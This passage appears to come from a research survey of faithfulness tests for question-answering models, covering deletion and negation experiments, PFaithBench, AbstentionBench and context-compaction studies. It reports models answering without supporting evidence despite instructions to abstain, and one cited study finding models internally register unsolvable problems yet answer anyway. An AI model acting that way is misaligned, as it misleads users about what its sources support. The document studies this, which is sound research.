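Despite this drop, RoBERTa-large is still not faithful, since it abstained on only 3.9% of the questions with generated sentences included. Its F1 on these questions is 40.3, far above its exact match of 18.4, so many of its replies share words with the original answer. It may often have selected a longer span of the generated sentence that contained the answer.

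The form of the inserted text also affects how often models abstain. On CoQA, BERT-base abstained about 144 times with fragments and 444 times with generated sentences, even though the second set is smaller. On HotpotQA, XLNet-large went from about 43 abstentions to 613. Some of these two models' over-answering in the main experiment was thus caused by the fragments.

The version with generated sentences still has two weaknesses. The correct answer is still in the text and is often the only phrase of the right type. Some of the new sentences also restore part of the support for that answer. One deleted sentence says that Andrew's mother packed a lunch for him and his grandfather, and in its replacement, a speaker says "I packed them a lunch", which a reader could attribute to the mother. In another case, the question is who created the film "Do the Right Thing", and the new sentence calls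 Spike Lee an acclaimed filmmaker. XLNet-base answered "Spike Lee", which is a sensible inference even for someone who has never heard of the film.

In an earlier experiment on HotpotQA, reported in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) had XLNet-base answer each question twice, each time with one of the two supporting paragraphs missing, and kept whichever answer the model scored higher. At least one of the two texts still contains the answer in its original place, so the answer doesn't have to be reinserted. A model that needs to combine the paragraphs should fail on both texts. Only 17.5 of XLNet-base's 71.9 F1 points depended on having both paragraphs together. A little fine-tuning on texts with missing paragraphs barely changed the results, so unfamiliar inputs are not a good explanation. This intervention is milder than deleting the whole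 rationale, because half of the evidence is always there. Still, most of XLNet-base's success on HotpotQA required less than the full evidence, and loose answer fragments can't explain this because none were inserted.

### Models that never learned to abstain

A careful reader who had to answer every question would also write "park" if given "Alan works in an office. park." and asked where Alan goes after work. A fine-tuned model is in nearly the same position, since its training rarely or never rewarded abstaining. It could therefore keep its answer after a deletion even if it had read the rationale properly before. Chaturvedi and colleagues are right that the replies are unfaithful, but the scores alone don't establish their explanation, that the models rely on superficial cues.

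Scarce examples of "unknown" do not explain everything, however. All six models trained on the same CoQA questions, yet after deletion BERT-base abstained on 2% of questions and XLNet-large on 32%. XLNet-large still abstained on 26% when a complete sentence replaced the fragment, so the odd look of the shortened text probably did not cause the abstentions. The roughly 1,370 examples of "unknown" were evidently enough for XLNet-large to learn something about missing evidence, but too few for BERT-base.

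Fact checking offers a cleaner comparison because its models assign one of a fixed set of labels, which can include "not enough information". The claim to be checked already contains the fact in question, so researchers can delete evidence without putting anything back. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on three datasets. Two of these, FEVER and VitaminC, have the "not enough information" label. The researchers deleted sentences or grammatically optional phrases from the evidence and had people judge whether the rest was still sufficient. They used only claims that all three models had classified correctly with the full evidence.

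Even with this label, the models often failed to notice that necessary information was missing. For FEVER and VitaminC, the researchers drew 600 cases in which all three models treated the remaining evidence as sufficient, and people disagreed in 219 of them. The researchers selected cases by whether the models agreed, so this is not a general error rate. In another 600 cases, all three models switched to "not enough information", and people agreed in 578. The models were usually right to abstain, but they did so too rarely. Across the three datasets, they recognised 63% of the cases in which a missing date left the evidence insufficient, but only 21% of those with a missing adverbial. An adverbial can be a single word, such as "heavily" in the statement that someone heavily revised a screenplay. Deleting it leaves the evidence looking almost the same, but no longer supports a claim of heavy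 revision.

### What kind of "unknown" example a model needs

Examples of abstention are not enough if they are too easy. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) expanded SQuAD with more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowd workers wrote to look like answerable ones. A strong system that scored 86% F1 on the old dataset scored only 66% on the new one, SQuAD 2.0.

Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, compared easy and hard examples directly. They fine-tuned T5, a model that writes its answers, on real search questions, some paired with a randomly chosen passage and the correct output "unanswerable". The model then abstained on 98.0% of new random passages but only 1.1% of passages that discussed the question without answering it. Apparently T5 had learned the shortcut of recognising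 a change of topic.

They then had ChatGPT write passages that discuss the question and mention the correct answer without linking the two. These passages closely resemble the CoQA stories with a generated sentence. T5 returned the correct answer in 70.7% of cases, gave an answer not in the passage in 26.5%, and abstained in 0.4%. When a wrong answer of the same type replaced the correct one, T5 returned the wrong answer in 60.2% of cases. The difference of about ten points suggests that stored knowledge helped somewhat. Most of the effect came from the presence of a suitable phrase, which supports Chaturvedi and colleagues' superficial-cue explanation.

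After Abdumalikov and colleagues added the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to the training data, T5 abstained on 99.9% of passages that only discuss the question and on 100% of those that only mention the answer. They did not repeat the test with passages that do both, or report whether T5 had also begun to abstain when the passage did answer the question. Still, the result shows that a model of this type can learn to abstain on misleading texts, and that the earlier 1.1% was due more to its training examples than to a fixed limit. The deletion experiments support this, since the six models abstained on over 90% of deleted texts after training on such texts.

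### Separating failure to abstain from failure to read

A forced choice could distinguish between the two explanations without retraining. Researchers could add two fragments of the same type, such as "park. museum.", to both the truncated story and the story without the rationale, and vary their order. A model that reads the rationale but cannot abstain should choose "park" when the rationale is present, and choose "park" and "museum" about equally often when it is absent. A model that ignores the rationale should choose "park" as often with the rationale as without it. Invented stories would work best, because a model that answers from stored knowledge would also give the same answer with or without the rationale. The test would not prove that a model understands the rationale, since the model could choose "park" only because the word appears close to "after work".

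A second check would use the scores that the models already compute for each answer. If deleting the rationale raises the score for "unknown" relative to the other answers, but not enough to make it the top answer, the model has detected the deletion and its training has kept it from abstaining. If the score does not change, it is more likely that the model failed to read the text. Chaturvedi and colleagues report only how often the models answer "unknown".

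Evidence from newer, prompted models suggests that an unchanged answer can hide an effect of this kind. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) used HotpotQA and a similar dataset to compare two deletions from the same paragraph, one of a supporting sentence and the other of an irrelevant sentence of exactly the same length. Before writing an answer, a model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible first token. Lei and Liu correlated these scores before and after each deletion and subtracted the result from 1, so a larger number means a bigger change in the pattern of scores.

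They then looked only at pairs in which neither deletion changed the answer. In 82.7% of these pairs, deleting the supporting sentence altered the preferences more than deleting the irrelevant one, compared with 50% expected by chance. The original answer's likelihood fell more after the supporting sentence was deleted in only 53.9% of pairs. That measure is close to comprehensiveness, so a comprehensiveness score near zero does not show that the rationale had no influence. Stored knowledge explains few of the unchanged answers. In 751 pairs, the deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of a name linking the two paragraphs, and the models could answer only 87 of these questions correctly without any text.

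The shift in preferences could partly reflect topic. A ranking program given only the question and the deleted sentence identifies the supporting sentence about 76% of the time, so the wording alone often shows which sentence is relevant. Lei and Liu also tested models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, many times the size of BERT, and nobody has applied their measure to the six fine-tuned models. Their result still weakens the inference that the rationale played no part in an answer because the answer stayed the same after deletion.

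## Deletion experiments on prompted models

BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet could abstain only through an output that their training had rarely or never rewarded. A prompted model writes its reply freely and can follow an instruction to abstain. If it answers without evidence despite that instruction, a shortage of "unknown" examples in one dataset is no longer a good explanation. The first deletion tests on prompted models apparently did not include such an instruction, which limits the conclusions they can support.

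### InstructGPT

Chaturvedi and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 the same shortened texts they gave the fine-tuned models. The table shows the percentage of replies that exactly match the original answer, with F1 in brackets; lower scores are better.

| | CoQA, rationale deleted | CoQA, generated sentence | HotpotQA, rationale deleted | HotpotQA, generated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
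| text-davinci-002 | 46.4 (58.5) | 40.4 (53.3) | 14.1 (32.2) | 11.4 (29.5) |
| text-davinci-003 | 28.0 (45.6) | 17.3 (34.9) | 25.6 (41.7) | 18.0 (34.1) |

On CoQA, text-davinci-002 repeated the original answer after deletion about as often as XLNet did, while text-davinci-003 repeated it less often than any of the six fine-tuned models. On HotpotQA, both models repeated it far less often than the fine-tuned models, which did so 48% to 70% of the time. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the InstructGPT models do not respond appropriately to deletion.

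However, they mention neither an option in the prompt to reply "unknown" nor an instruction to rely on the text alone. The scores therefore show what these two models did by default, but not whether they could have recognised the missing evidence if told to look for it.

Exact match also doesn't distinguish abstentions from new wrong answers or wordier versions of the original answer, so it is unclear what the models did when they didn't repeat that answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues report abstention rates for the fine-tuned models but not for InstructGPT, and they give no InstructGPT scores on the intact texts. On HotpotQA, text-davinci-002 has an F1 more than twice its exact match of 14.1%, so many of its replies share words with the original answer. Its low exact match may be due as much to long replies as to abstentions.

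Reinserting the answer gave InstructGPT an unnecessary hint because, unlike a span-selecting model, it can write an answer that does not occur in the text. When a generated sentence replaced the reinserted fragment, exact match fell by 3 to 11 points. Deleting the rationale and adding nothing would have been a cleaner test.

### PFaithBench

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, PFaithBench, that avoids most of these problems. It pairs each question with two texts, one sufficient to answer it and one that lacks the key information. Earlier benchmarks such as FaithEval use different questions for texts with and without an answer, so a difference in scores could come from the questions. One PFaithBench question is about the year Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The sufficient passage dates the beginnings of compulsory education to 1852 in Massachusetts, and the insufficient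 passage is the same except that it omits the place and year.

The pairs come from four sources:

| Source of the questions | How the insufficient text was made | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions are meant to need several passages | An irrelevant passage replaces one with a key fact | 1,000 |
| SQuAD | A language model removes or blurs the key information | 762 |
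| ConFiQA, texts that agree with the facts | As for SQuAD | 791 |
| ConFiQA, texts altered to contradict the facts | As for SQuAD | 791 |

Zhang and colleagues began with 1,000 examples of each type. Two postgraduate students read the rewritten texts and kept only those that no longer contained enough evidence, which removed 24% of the SQuAD examples and 21% of the ConFiQA ones. All 1,000 multi-passage pairs remained. Some of those texts probably still support the answer, because Trivedi and colleagues' experiment with XLNet suggests that many HotpotQA questions need only one of their two paragraphs. The SQuAD results are therefore more reliable.

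The prompt tells the model to use only the supplied text, to reason step by step if the text is sufficient, and otherwise to write "I don't know" instead of guessing. Another language model compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it correct, wrong or an abstention. A reply that notes the text doesn't contain the answer but then offers a guess counts as an answer. This rule would be harsh in ordinary use, where such a reply can be helpful, but it is fair here because the prompt forbids guessing.

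Let y⁺ be the reply to the sufficient text and y⁻ the reply to the insufficient one. The main measures are these probabilities:

over-answering = P(y⁻ is correct or wrong)

over-abstention = P(y⁺ is an abstention)

leakage = P(y⁻ is correct)

combined accuracy = P(y⁺ is correct and y⁻ is an abstention)

A reply is "correct" if it matches the reference answer, even if the text doesn't support it. Zhang and colleagues call combined accuracy "strict faithfulness accuracy."

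Suppose a model sees 100 pairs. On the sufficient texts, it gives 80 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, and abstains 8 times. On the insufficient texts, it abstains 70 times, gives the reference answer 10 times and gives a different answer 20 times. Over-abstention is 8%, over-answering 30% and leakage 10%. Combined accuracy could be from 50% to 70%, depending on how many of the 80 correct answers and 70 correct abstentions are on the same questions. If the two were independent, it would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

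Whether a model answers a pair's sufficient text correctly is nearly unrelated to whether it abstains on the insufficient one. On the SQuAD pairs, Llama-3.1-70B answers 86.9% of the sufficient texts correctly and abstains on 79.0% of the insufficient ones. If the two were independent, its combined accuracy would be the product, 68.6%, and the measured figure is 68.9%. For Qwen3.6-27B without its thinking mode, the product is 69.6% and the combined accuracy is 69.4%. This may be because two effects cancel out. A clearly worded question helps with both texts, while a familiar fact helps with the sufficient text but makes the model more likely to answer when the text is insufficient.

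### How often models answer without evidence

Zhang and colleagues ran 39 tests on models with public weights, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, the newest from April 2026. Twelve of the models are from the Qwen series and appear twice, with and without thinking, so there are 27 distinct models. These are some of the results in per cent, averaged over the four sets of pairs:

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Combined accuracy |
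|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 8.7 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.2 | 9.8 | 50.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no thinking | 32.1 | 5.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no thinking | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |

Zhang and colleagues count 35 of the 39 as leaning towards over-answering, although their reported averages show this for 34. Either way, instructing the models to abstain did not solve the problem. Olmo-3-7B has the lowest over-answering rate, so a deletion test alone would have ranked it first, but it also abstains on almost half of the texts that contain the answer.

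Qwen3.5-9B has the best combined accuracy, 64.4%, but still fails on more than a third of the pairs. Some of these failures come from the ConFiQA texts that contradict the facts, where models often miss the answer even when the text states it. Llama-3.1-70B is correct on 85.5% of the factual ConFiQA texts and 30.3% of the altered ones.

### Does reasoning first help?

Switching on thinking, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, raised over-answering by 15 to 36 percentage points in ten of the twelve Qwen models. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate doubled from 27.9% to 56.6%, while correct answers on the sufficient texts rose only from 78.5% to 81.4%. The same model's over-answering on the SQuAD pairs rose from 26.3% to 54.5%, so faulty multi-passage texts do not explain the increase.

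Long reasoning usually makes abstention worse in this series, but thinking cut Qwen3.5-9B's over-answering from 32.1% to 17.3% and gave it the highest combined accuracy of all 39 tests. Over-answering by Qwen3.5-2B barely changed.

Every model is prompted to write out its reasoning. The comparison is therefore between the Qwen models' built-in thinking mode and prompted reasoning, and it includes no test without reasoning.

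Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training that rewards correct final answers and treats abstentions as errors. If a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average and an abstention scores 0, so a model trained this way should learn to guess. This is plausible, but it does not explain why Qwen3.5-9B behaves so differently from other models in the same series.

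*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader benchmark, found the same tendency. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, including questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. Most of these questions are unanswerable for reasons other than a sentence missing from a text, so the agreement with PFaithBench suggests a general failure to abstain more than a specific weakness in reading.

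Some of these models may detect the gap in the text and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain when it isn't. Lei and Liu's finding that deleting evidence shifts a model's preferences among possible first tokens, even when the answer stays the same, is consistent with this. But an unsolvable problem differs from a text with a gap, so the result for unsolvable problems may not carry over.

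The two benchmarks only partly agree on whether larger models are better at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that they were hardly better. In PFaithBench, over-answering is almost 20 points lower for Llama-3.1-70B than for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, it falls from 84% at 0.6 billion parameters to 41% at 8 billion, but rises to 56% at 32 billion.

### Answers recalled from memory

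A model that still answers "1852" after the year is deleted from the passage may have learned the date in training. Zhang and colleagues use leakage to estimate how often this happens, and find that leakage increases with model size within most model families, as one would expect if larger models store more facts. This is compatible with the drop in over-answering between the two Llama models, because a larger model can answer less often without evidence and still be right more often when it does answer.

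Average leakage ranges from 6% of the insufficient texts for the Olmo models to 15% for the Llama models. Dividing leakage by over-answering gives the share of unsupported answers that match the reference, which is between 15% and 41% depending on the model family. By this measure, most unsupported answers are not correctly recalled facts.

However, the measure is rough. It is too high when a careful reader could still work out the answer from a supposedly insufficient text, or when the model guesses correctly. It is too low for texts that contradict the facts. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the altered text says that the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan, and Llama-3.3-70B correctly answers "Catalan". With that sentence removed, the model answers "Spanish", reasoning that she was born in Havana. Zhang and colleagues present this as a typical case of leakage, but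 the reference answer for this pair is "Catalan", so "Spanish" is wrong under their formula and does not add to the leakage score.

Leakage scores can differ greatly between factual and altered texts. In one training experiment, a Llama model that answered nearly every time the text was insufficient had a leakage of 30.0% on the factual ConFiQA pairs and 1.8% on the altered ones, although the questions were the same.

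The Cabello example also shows how hard it is to separate memory from inference. The shortened text still gives her birthplace, so the model needed only the general knowledge that people in Cuba speak Spanish. Many readers would make the same inference, but if told not to guess, they should say that the text doesn't settle the question. Asking the questions without any text, as Lei and Liu did, tests more directly what a model has stored, and there too memory explained few of the unchanged answers.

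### Removing and restoring evidence for gpt-6-luna

The models in PFaithBench all have public weights. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a closed model in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, a study of context compaction, in which a system shortens the text it carries from one step of a task to the next. They cut texts down to the sentences needed for one question and then asked other questions about what remained. For those later questions, the shortening often amounts to a deletion intervention.

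Their main model was gpt-6-luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model. They used it through an interface that returns a probability for each of several fixed answers instead of text. For passages from MultiRC, the model judged whether a proposed answer was correct given the passage, and the instructions defined "no" as "not supported or incorrect". The model therefore always had a way to reject an unsupported answer, while BERT in practice did not.

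One of the passages is a seven-sentence biography of the Russian writer Alexander Pushkin. Given the whole passage, gpt-6-luna assigned a probability of 0.99 to the statement that he was being transferred from the capital in 1820. Given only the first two sentences, which don't mention the transfer, it assigned 0.00. Pushkin's life is well documented, so the model may well have learned about the transfer in training, but it did not use that knowledge here. Yao and colleagues chose this passage as an illustration, and their averages are less clear-cut.

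Yao and colleagues tested whether the model's answers had changed because evidence was missing or because the text was damaged by putting deleted sentences back. They used passages cut to a quarter of their sentences and examined 2,795 judgments that were right on the full passage but became wrong after some of the evidence was deleted. In one version, they restored deleted evidence. In the other, the placebo, they restored the same number of deleted sentences that were not evidence for any question. Restoring evidence reversed 46% of the changes, and the placebo reversed 20%.

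For 801 of the judgments, the restored sentences included all the deleted evidence for the question. In these cases, restoration reversed 86% of the changes, compared with 21% for the placebo. When only part of the evidence was restored, restoration reversed 31% and the placebo 19%. This is the kind of insertion test that Mueller recommends, with a control for the amount of text, and it is good evidence that gpt-6-luna's judgments depend on the relevant sentences. The placebo reversed 20% of the changes overall, perhaps because it included useful sentences that the annotators missed, or because having more of the passage generally helps a reader.

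The model, gpt-6-luna, also often detected missing evidence. Yao and colleagues asked it whether each passage contained the information needed to answer a question. Given one question that had lost evidence and one that had kept all of it, the model rated the passage as less sufficient for the first about 83% of the time.

A second experiment compared versions of a text that had the same number of sentences, with and without the evidence for a claim. It used 200 Wikipedia texts from the fact-checking dataset FEVER and 792 articles on clinical trials from the dataset Evidence Inference. A typical claim about a trial is that one treatment produced a statistically significant difference in some outcome compared with another. Yao and colleagues again began with a quarter of each text's sentences, then swapped sentences so that one version contained all the annotated evidence for the claim and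 the other contained none. The versions with evidence were slightly longer (for FEVER, an average of 117 tokens against 106).

The model then judged whether the passage supported the claim. The table gives the percentage of judgments that agree with the claim's label, which says whether the claim is true according to the full text:

| | Evidence included | Evidence removed | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
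| FEVER, all claims | 95 | 45 | 95 |
| FEVER, true claims | 94 | 21 | 94 |
| FEVER, false claims | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| Clinical trials, all claims | 90 | 72 | 90 |
| Clinical trials, true claims | 82 | 50 | 81 |
| Clinical trials, false claims | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The model did as well with a quarter of the sentences as with the full text when that quarter included the evidence. Removing the evidence lowered agreement by 50 points on FEVER and 18 on the clinical trials. The texts with and without the evidence were both shortened and had gaps, so damage to the text cannot easily explain the difference.

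### When the right label is the wrong answer

The 72% on clinical trials does not show that gpt-6-luna handles missing evidence well. Once the evidence is deleted, the faithful answer is that the passage does not support the claim, whether the claim is true or false. Scoring by agreement with the label marks that answer wrong for every true claim and right for every false one. The 98% on false claims therefore does not indicate whether the model used the passage, since "no" is correct with or without the evidence.

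The figures for true claims are the informative ones, because agreement after deletion means over-answering. The model still called 21% of the true FEVER claims and 50% of the true claims about clinical trials supported. Some of these judgments may be legitimate. Articles on clinical trials tend to repeat their main result in several places, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence annotations are incomplete. A passage may therefore still state the result after all the annotated evidence is deleted, as in the CoQA story about Sandy's father.

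In a further test, the model could answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". When a random quarter of the sentences remained and none of them was annotated as evidence for the claim, it chose "not enough info" for 81% of the FEVER claims and 62% of the trial claims. When half of the trial sentences remained, still without the annotated evidence, the figure fell to 41%. This drop would be expected if the extra sentences often repeated the result.

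The scoring rule can determine whether one way of shortening a text appears better than another. Yao and colleagues compared FEVER texts shortened at random with texts shortened to suit another claim about the same document. When they scored replies by agreement with the label, the model did 25 points better on the texts shortened to suit another claim (62% against 37%). They then scored each reply by what the remaining text supported, so that "not enough info" was correct if all the evidence was gone. The scores were 83% and 84%, with no detectable difference. The sentences chosen to suit another claim had preserved more evidence, which made the label easier to recover, but the model was no better at judging what the remaining text supported.

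A correct label can also be mistaken for successful reading when the remaining text doesn't support it. LLMLingua-2, a tool that shortens texts by deleting single words, raised gpt-6-luna's label accuracy on FEVER by 21 points compared with deleting random sentences, and the whole gain was on true claims. When at most a fifth of the meaningful words in the evidence survived, the model still called 56% of the true claims supported, compared with 27% after random sentence deletion. The scattered words may have conveyed enough of the meaning, or they may have prompted the model to recall the fact. Yao and colleagues could not tell which, because the tool left part of the evidence in place for 99% of the claims.

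The same ambiguity affects studies in which models write free answers. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses a language model to sort replies into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations by comparing them with a reference answer. A fact recalled from memory therefore counts as a correct answer even if the supplied text never mentions it. PFaithBench would count the same reply as over-answering. Researchers can use either scheme, but a test of semantic faithfulness has to record separately whether the text supports the reply.

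A model may score well without seeing any text. Yao and colleagues also tested gpt-6-luna on questions about long conversations, with four possible answers and no option to say that the information was missing. It chose correctly 98% of the time when the evidence was present and 85% when it was not. With the entire conversation removed, it scored 81%. The wrong options were answers to other questions about the same conversation, so many probably did not fit the question. After the researchers wrote harder options, the score without any text fell to 60%, still well above the 25% expected from random choice.

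## Negation experiments and other reversals of the text

A model that keeps its answer after a deletion may have had little practice in abstaining. This does not explain why a model keeps its answer after a negation, because the rewritten text still contains an answer. For a yes/no question, the correct answer is reversed, and the six fine-tuned models had seen both answers many times in training.

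### How the researchers reversed the texts

Chaturvedi and colleagues drew 275 yes/no questions at random from CoQA and rewrote each rationale by hand to reverse the correct answer. They used the truncated stories, so no later sentence could contradict the new version. For HotpotQA, they rewrote the texts for 159 of the 458 yes/no questions in the development set.

Only about 25 of the 275 CoQA rewrites just add or remove a "no" or "not", as when "six corn plants" becomes "but no corn plants". About 47 others do this and make other changes too. In one news story, for example, a man says his wife tried to help a boy and spent hours in a park consoling him. In the rewrite, she did not try to help and spent the hours tormenting him.

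The other 203 rewrites reverse the answer through different wording. In one story, someone had apparently kicked in a door, and the question is whether the house was broken into. Adding only "not" would have a police official tell a newspaper that nobody had kicked in a door, which is odd enough that it could itself affect a model's answer. In the rewrite, the door was open, so the killers may have been invited in.

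Nearly all the yes/no questions in HotpotQA ask whether two people or things have something in common, such as whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. For these questions, the researchers changed a detail about one of the two, for example changing a person's nationality from American to Australian.

### Why combined accuracy matters more than the drop

The tables give the percentage of right answers on the original texts, the percentage on the modified texts, and combined accuracy. Combined accuracy is the share of pairs that a model answered correctly both before and after the change. The last column is calculated from the other three.

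| CoQA, 275 pairs | Original | Modified | Combined | Reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 | 46 |
| BERT-large | 84.7 | 65.1 | 52.0 | 54 |
| RoBERTa-base | 81.8 | 61.8 | 47.6 | 52 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.2 | 72.7 | 67.3 | 68 |
| XLNet-base | 85.1 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 54 |
| XLNet-large | 90.2 | 68.7 | 59.6 | 60 |
| text-davinci-002 | 88.0 | 61.1 | 53.5 | 58 |
| text-davinci-003 | 94.2 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 58 |

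| HotpotQA, 159 pairs | Original | Modified | Combined | Reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.6 | 39.0 | 8.8 | 10 |
| BERT-large | 71.1 | 39.0 | 10.1 | 10 |
| RoBERTa-base | 61.6 | 45.9 | 9.4 | 11 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.9 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 51 |
| XLNet-base | 69.8 | 37.1 | 6.9 | 7 |
| XLNet-large | 84.3 | 47.8 | 33.3 | 35 |
| text-davinci-002 | 79.2 | 49.7 | 31.4 | 34 |
| text-davinci-003 | 90.0 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 52 |

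The calculation assumes that every reply is "yes" or "no". The right answers to the two versions are opposites, so a model changes its reply only if it gets both versions right or both wrong. BERT-base got both versions right for 8.8% of the HotpotQA pairs. It got only the original right for 68.6 − 8.8 = 59.8%, and only the modified version for 39.0 − 8.8 = 30.2%. This leaves 1.2% with both wrong. BERT-base therefore changed its reply in 8.8 + 1.2 = 10.0% of pairs, or about 16 of 159. In the other 90%, reversing the evidence made no difference to its answer. The general formula is

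reply changed = 100 − original − modified + 2 × combined.

For RoBERTa-large on CoQA, this gives 100 − 94.2 − 72.7 + 134.6 = 67.7%. The assumption holds well here, since the percentages imply that RoBERTa-large got 74 questions right before the change and wrong after it, and Chaturvedi and colleagues report that it kept its answer in 73 cases. Where models replied with "unknown" or a span of text, the true share of changed replies may be higher than calculated.

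Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the CoQA results as a drop in accuracy of about 20%. The drop is similar for BERT-base (19.3 points) and RoBERTa-large (21.5 points), although RoBERTa-large changed its answer in 68% of pairs and BERT-base in only 46%. The drop equals the share of pairs where the model got only the original right minus the share where it got only the modified version right, so the two kinds of failure partly offset each other.

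An example of the second kind is a HotpotQA question that asks whether two documentaries, Agee and To Shoot an Elephant, are both about war. Agee is about a writer, and the rewrite adds "and his war with the US". XLNet-base answered "yes" both times, so its second answer counts towards its modified accuracy even though the rewrite didn't change it. On a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, a model that always answered "no" would show no drop in accuracy but have a combined accuracy of 0. RoBERTa-base has the smallest drop of the eight models on HotpotQA, 15.7 points, but a combined accuracy of only 9.4%.

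Guessing each answer at random would give a combined accuracy of about 25%. Four of the models score 10% or less on HotpotQA because, unlike random guesses, their replies are stable and depend mostly on things the rewrite did not change, such as the question.

Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that larger models do not handle negation better, which is consistent with the drops. In combined accuracy, however, the large version of each fine-tuned model beats the small one on both datasets. The difference is only two questions for BERT on HotpotQA, but RoBERTa rises from 9.4% to 49.1%.

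The two InstructGPT models did no better than the best fine-tuned ones. On CoQA, text-davinci-003 matched RoBERTa-large on the original stories but scored 11 points lower on the modified ones. Its score dropped by 33 points and text-davinci-002's by 27, both more than the 20% that Chaturvedi and colleagues mention for these models too.

### How hard were the rewritten texts?

RoBERTa-large failed to switch its answer about as often when the rewrite only added or removed a "not" (6 of about 25 cases, or 24%) as it did on the other rewrites (67 of about 250, or 27%). Chaturvedi and colleagues say that the models could generally handle these simple rewrites, because they account for only 6 of RoBERTa-large's 73 unchanged answers, but few of the rewrites were that simple.

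Better evidence comes from single sentences the researchers generated from a template, such as "The blue car was standing in front of a house that was not red." Both InstructGPT models answered every question about these sentences correctly, so they are unlikely to have failed on the stories because they overlooked a plain "not." But the stories are much longer than one sentence, so the kind of rewrite may not be the only reason the models did worse on them.

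Some of the failures on rewritten stories are clear errors. In one story, "Mr. Earl was wifeless" became "Mr. Earl was married", but BERT-large still answered "no" to "Is Mr. Earl married?". Matching the word "married" alone would have given the right answer. In a rewritten text about Leeds, timber replaced wool as the dominant industry, but BERT-base still said that wool was the strongest.

Other rewrites require an inference that readers might dispute. In one, an open door makes it possible that the killers were invited in, but a careful reader could say it's unclear whether anyone broke in. The expected answer is "no", and "unknown" counts as an error. In another, a fish called Asta and her friend receive a note in a bottle and need another bottle to send a reply. In the rewrite, they never find a suitable one. The expected answer to "Did they write back?" is "no", though they could have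 written a reply and been unable to send it.

Chaturvedi and colleagues report no human score on the rewritten texts, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from questionable expected answers. RoBERTa-large got 27% of the modified CoQA questions wrong, but if people disagreed with the expected answer a tenth of the time, its real error rate could be considerably lower. Questionable expected answers would not explain the HotpotQA results of the four weakest models, which almost never changed their answers.

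The samples are also small, so the margin of error for combined accuracy is about ±6 points on CoQA and, for scores near 50%, ±8 points on HotpotQA. That is precise enough to distinguish BERT-base from RoBERTa-large, but not text-davinci-003 from XLNet-large on CoQA. Training on texts with deleted rationales did not significantly change any of the results.

### Contrast sets and CondaQA

Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, also involve scoring similar texts as a group. A contrast set consists of a test item and slightly edited versions of it, usually with different right answers. A model that relies on a shortcut will often get some versions right but should rarely get all of them right.

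Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, applied this method to negation and added the human comparison missing from the CoQA experiment. Their dataset has 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation. They counted 219 different negating expressions, including "in the absence of" and the first syllable of "illegal". Crowd workers edited each passage in three ways:

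| Edit | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording, but not the meaning | A population that was "not homogeneous" becomes "heterogeneous" |
| Scope | What the negation applies to | At first both selling alcohol and transporting it are illegal, then only selling it is |
| Affirmative | The negation is gone | A statement that something did not happen becomes a statement that it did |

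The workers then wrote questions about what the negated statement implies and answered them for all four versions of the passage. In one passage, a biographer says that Disraeli disliked how middle-class his origins were. The question is whether a biography exploring that upbringing would have flattered him. To answer it, the reader has to work out how such a person would feel, as well as find the negation.

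Affirmative edits changed the right answer for 77.7% of the questions and scope edits for 70.6%, so a model can't succeed by switching its answer whenever the text changes. Five people checked each question in the development and test sets, and the researchers mostly kept only those on which at least four agreed. To test whether the edits left traces, they trained a BERT model to recognise the type of edit from the passage alone. It was right 34.4% of the time, which they describe as only a little better than chance.

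Group consistency is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for all four versions. For the original and a single edit, it is the same measure as combined accuracy. These are some of the results in per cent:

| | Accuracy | All four versions | Original and affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 47.8 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 54.1 | 13.6 | 27.2 |
| text-davinci-002, no examples | 54.0 | 16.3 | 27.8 |
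| text-davinci-002, examples and written reasoning | 66.3 | 27.3 | 44.9 |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, fine-tuned | 73.3 | 42.2 | 57.2 |
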